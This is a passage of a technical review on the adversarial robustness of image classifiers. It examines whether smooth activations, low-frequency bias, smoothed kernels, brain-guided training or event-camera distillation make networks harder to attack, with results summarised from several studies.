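$$\left(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\right)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation, $z$ its input, $x$ the input that the weight multiplies, $v$ the unit's outgoing weight and $y$ the target. With $v = 0.5$, $x = 1$, an error $f-y$ of 0.2 and a slope $\sigma'$ of 0.5, the first term is about 0.06. The second is 0.1 when $\sigma'' = 1$ and 0.7 when $\sigma'' = 7$. A sharp bend can therefore make the loss much more curved with respect to the weights, especially where the network still makes large errors.

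The researchers measured the overall size of such second derivatives and found that it was smallest in the same range, from 4 to 10. They argue that a flatter loss in this sense helps robustness carry over to new images. However, they measured ordinarily trained networks, not the adversarially trained ones whose robustness they wanted to explain, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't test it directly.

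The study didn't measure the decision boundary's curvature or the distance to it, so it doesn't show that the best activations produce flatter boundaries or that intermediate curvature is best. Low-curvature networks, which also soften the activation, gained little robustness unless training also reduced the slope of the loss.

Smoother activations can appear to reduce robustness. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, replaced the ReLUs in a CLIP ResNet-50 with a smoother version and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. At the smoothest setting used in the attack tests, accuracy on clean images rose from 96.01% to 96.69%, but accuracy under PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.03 fell from 41.21% to 26.59%.

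The attack was probably too weak to show that the boundary had moved closer, since ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks usually have almost no accuracy left at this limit. The original network also kept 88.29% accuracy under one form of repeated FGSM but only 27.52% under one with momentum, so the result depended heavily on how the attack searched. Smoother activations may simply have given PGD more useful gradients. Better gradients may not explain everything, because accuracy also fell from 15.56% to 3.64% under Pixle, which rearranges pixels without using gradients. However, Pixle doesn't keep its changes within the same small limit, and its results went up and down between the intermediate settings.

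## Does relying less on high frequencies make a network robust?

Relying less on high spatial frequencies does not by itself make a network robust. Adversarially trained networks tend to rely on low frequencies, and so do networks trained to imitate recordings of brain activity, which are also harder to attack than ordinary networks. But when researchers pushed networks towards low frequencies directly, robustness often stayed the same or rose only slightly, and the larger gains may have had other causes.

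### Why low-frequency attacks remain

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images from which they had removed all but the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 Fourier frequencies. They compared it with an ordinary and an adversarially trained network:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with only the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
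|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.43% | 17.93% | 0.00% |
| Filtered images | 92.03% | 45.29% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 81.98% | 57.82% | 51.69% |

The network trained on filtered images hardly used the high frequencies that the filter removed. Its accuracy was 91.45% without them and 92.03% with them. PGD attacks still fooled it almost every time, with perturbations concentrated at the low frequencies it used. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, networks trained this way had 0% accuracy under attack.

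Ignoring a frequency band protects a network from perturbations in that band, but an attacker can still use all the others. The decision boundary can be just as close in those bands, or closer. In the earlier example of a classifier with two useful waves, ignoring the fine wave cut the $\ell_2$ boundary distance from 1.00 to 0.80, because the score lost the fine wave's contribution.

Ignoring fine detail makes a network more robust if the network was giving that detail far too much weight. Suppose an image contains a broad wave of strength 1 and a fine wave of strength 0.1, and a linear classifier gives them weights of 1 and 3. The score is 1.3, and the image's distance from the decision boundary is $1.3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.41$. If the classifier ignores the fine wave, the score falls to 1 but the distance rises to 1.

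The benefit should therefore depend on the data, as Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, found. They added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x_{\text{low}})\|^2,$$

which pushes the network to give an image and its low-pass version the same logits. With PGD perturbations of up to 0.03, or about 8/255, accuracy reached 41% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0% at every filter setting.

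Even the SVHN result is not clear evidence that ignoring high frequencies helps, because an ordinary SVHN network was already insensitive to the highest ones. In a second experiment, Bernhard and colleagues added a matching penalty for the high-pass version of each image, which encourages the network to use high frequencies as well as low ones. Accuracy under attack rose to 36% on the ImageNet subset and 12% on CIFAR-10. Both penalties encourage the logits to stay stable when much of an image is removed, so the gains may instead come from a general reduction in the network's sensitivity.

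### Smoothing the kernels of a trained network

A more direct method is to change a network's kernels after training. Wang and colleagues noticed that neighbouring weights in the first layer of adversarially trained networks tend to be similar, so these kernels respond weakly to fine patterns. They imitated this by adding to each first-layer weight a multiple $\rho$ of its eight neighbours:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\,\text{next to}\,(i,j)} w_{hk}.$$

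They repeated the outermost weights at the edges of the kernel. In one dimension with $\rho = 1$, the kernel $(-1, 2, -1)$, which picks out fine detail, becomes $(0, 0, 0)$, while $(1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 3, 3)$. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. A perturbation limit of 0.09 is about 23/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, $\rho = 0.1$ | 81.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
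| Ordinary, $\rho = 1$ | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, $\rho = 1$ | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

The strongest smoothing raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack by about eight points but lowered its accuracy on clean images by more than 22 points. It made the adversarially trained network less robust to perturbations of size 0.03, the size used in its training, and more robust only to much larger ones.

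Part of the gain may come from gradient masking. Tripling the perturbation limit barely lowered the smoothed ordinary network's accuracy, although a larger limit should make an attack much stronger. The smoothing also makes a two-dimensional kernel of equal weights nine times as strong, which could mask gradients by enlarging the logits. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels, but that such kernels don't always make a network robust.

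### Networks trained to imitate the brain

Networks trained to resemble the visual system supported the idea that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) examined a ResNet-18 trained to match the similarities between images found in recordings from mouse visual cortex. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the smallest perturbation that changed the label to a chosen wrong class averaged 3.09/255, compared with 1.34/255 for an ordinary network. The perturbations were also lower in frequency, with half of their energy below 0.32 cycles per pixel, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network.

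A second network, trained to predict recordings from monkeys, fits this explanation less well. Its average smallest perturbation rose from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but the frequency that divided the energy in half fell only from 0.316 to 0.306. Li and colleagues also report that placing a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network made it more robust. Blurring the input can help against small perturbations without helping against larger ones, as the experiments on anti-aliasing showed at 2/255 and 8/255.

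Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, instead used brain scans of a volunteer who had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs. For each of seven visual regions, they trained one network to predict the region's response to a photograph. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify images from 50 ImageNet classes and, through a second output, to match the predicted responses. This "neural guidance" made the networks more robust, and regions later in visual processing helped more. V1 and V2, the earliest regions, helped least, and TO, a late region, helped most.

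The order was the same under AutoAttack. Guidance with random signals, or with responses to the wrong images, did not help as much, so the information in the brain responses must matter. The loss also changed more slowly around images in the guided networks. But this smoothness did not fully explain their robustness, because they resisted perturbations made for another network better than equally smooth networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

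### The human channel

People recognise objects mainly from a narrow band of middle frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured this band by adding noise at one range of frequencies at a time to greyscale photographs with reduced contrast. They recorded how much noise it took to lower accuracy to 50% in a task with 16 categories. The 14 people they tested were sensitive to noise in a band from about 28 to 56 cycles per image, which they call the "human channel". This band is one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The bands for 76 neural networks were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide.

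Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and found that the more robust ones had wider bands. This contradicts their suggestion that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. The width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under PGD. However, adversarial training could have widened the band and improved robustness separately, so the study doesn't show whether one caused the other.

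Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, looked for the human channel in the brain-guided networks. They computed PGD perturbations with a limit of 4/255 and measured what share of each perturbation's energy fell into each band. They then compared changes in these shares with changes in robustness across ten networks, seven with guidance from the brain and three controls. The strongest correlations were:

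| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These are rank correlations, so 0.98 means the networks came in almost the same order on both measures. The shifts were small, and a rank correlation doesn't measure their size.

The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a change in one band affects the shares of the others. Suppose 60% of a linear classifier's squared weights lie in the highest band, 25% in the human channel and 15% elsewhere. The energy of its shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation is divided in the same proportions. Halving the weights in the highest band reduces that band's squared weights from 60 units to 15, which raises the human channel's share from 25% to 45%. If the score stays the same, the distance to the boundary grows by about a third. The human channel's share and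 the robustness both rise, although the weights in that channel haven't changed. This can't fully explain the guided networks, because their share between 7 and 14 cycles also fell, but it shows how a band's share can correlate strongly with robustness even if the band plays no causal role.

### Changing the frequencies directly

To test for cause, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour particular bands. They did this by phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of every wave in an image but moves the crests of some waves to random positions. For a wave with phase $\phi$ and a random phase $\phi_r$, the new phase is

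$$\phi' = \text{angle of}\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for frequencies that should stay intact and 0 for those that should lose their structure. Values in between mix the original phase with a random one. For example, if the original phase is 0° and the random one is 90°, $M = 0.8$ gives a new phase of 14°.

Shao and colleagues scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, and tested the networks on unaltered images. They chose scrambling over filtering because a filter removes the other frequencies from only some images, so the network can still use them in the rest. Scrambling instead puts misleading structure at those frequencies. When they tried filters, the networks' frequency bias shifted less precisely and robustness didn't improve.

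They used several low-frequency masks. One kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Another matched the frequency response of the 1.5-pixel-wide blur that Li and colleagues had used. That blur still passes half the strength of a wave with 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image and 6% of one with 56, so earlier benefits from blurring could have come from the human channel. A third condition mixed several blur widths, following Jang and Tong's *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), which found that training on blurred images made a network's units prefer lower frequencies.

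The researchers measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, using PGD with $\ell_\infty$ limits from 1/255 to 7/255. Each condition had five networks.

| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, especially with a strong bias |
| Low frequencies, any of the three masks | Similar or slightly higher |
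| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except those below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The networks' perturbations showed that training had shifted their preferences towards the intended bands. A preference for the human channel therefore made the networks easier to attack, despite the correlation of 0.98. Of all the conditions, the combined condition gave perturbation spectra most like those of the brain-guided networks, yet robustness fell.

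Relying more on low frequencies did help a little. For a fair comparison with the guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks from the same kind of pretrained network. One, trained to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles, shifted its preference toward low frequencies about twice as far as the guided networks did but was no more robust than any of them. The other, trained with mixed masks, shifted up to four times as far and was as robust as the network guided by LO, a region that processes object shape.

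In Shao and colleagues' 2024 results, a network with a strong low-frequency bias was as robust as the LO-guided network, which was more robust than those guided by V1, V2 or V4. A strong low-frequency bias can therefore achieve as much as guidance from some brain regions. But the LO-guided network hardly shifted towards low frequencies, so it must have got most of its advantage in another way. The researchers suggest that guidance changes how a network arranges images of different classes in its internal representation, and that the frequency shift is a side effect. Networks trained with scrambled images mostly remained no more similar to the brain than ordinary ones, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

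The experiment covers one architecture, ResNet-18, and 50 ImageNet classes. It tests the robustness of the frequency-biased networks only with PGD, so some of the small gains might disappear under AutoAttack. It also measures robustness as plain accuracy under attack, so if scrambling half of the training images lowered clean accuracy, that alone could account for some of the drop in robustness. Scrambling preserves the strength of each wave, so networks could still use any class information in those strengths.

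### Learning from event cameras

An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures moving edges but not uniform areas. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs to train a second network that takes ordinary photographs as input. In this process, called distillation, the second network learns to match both the first network's output probabilities and the correct labels.

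The resulting ResNet-34 relied more on shape and was less sensitive to high-frequency noise. It was also more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-34 under FGSM and PGD attacks, although its clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Kihara and colleagues limit this claim to perturbations of at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and did not use AutoAttack. Across five architectures, distillation improved accuracy under attack in 19 of 30 comparisons. Most of the exceptions were in the two largest networks, where accuracy fell by as much as 20.7 points.

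A network taught with simple difference images, made by subtracting one altered view of a photograph from another, did slightly better under PGD than one trained by event-camera distillation, so the gain did not require event cameras. The areas under their accuracy curves were 10.2 and 8.9, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training and 24.1 for adversarial training.

The researchers then repeated the comparison, training both networks for longer and with stronger image augmentation. High-frequency noise still reduced the distilled network's accuracy by 4.2 points less than the ordinary network's, but the distilled network was no longer more accurate under adversarial attack.
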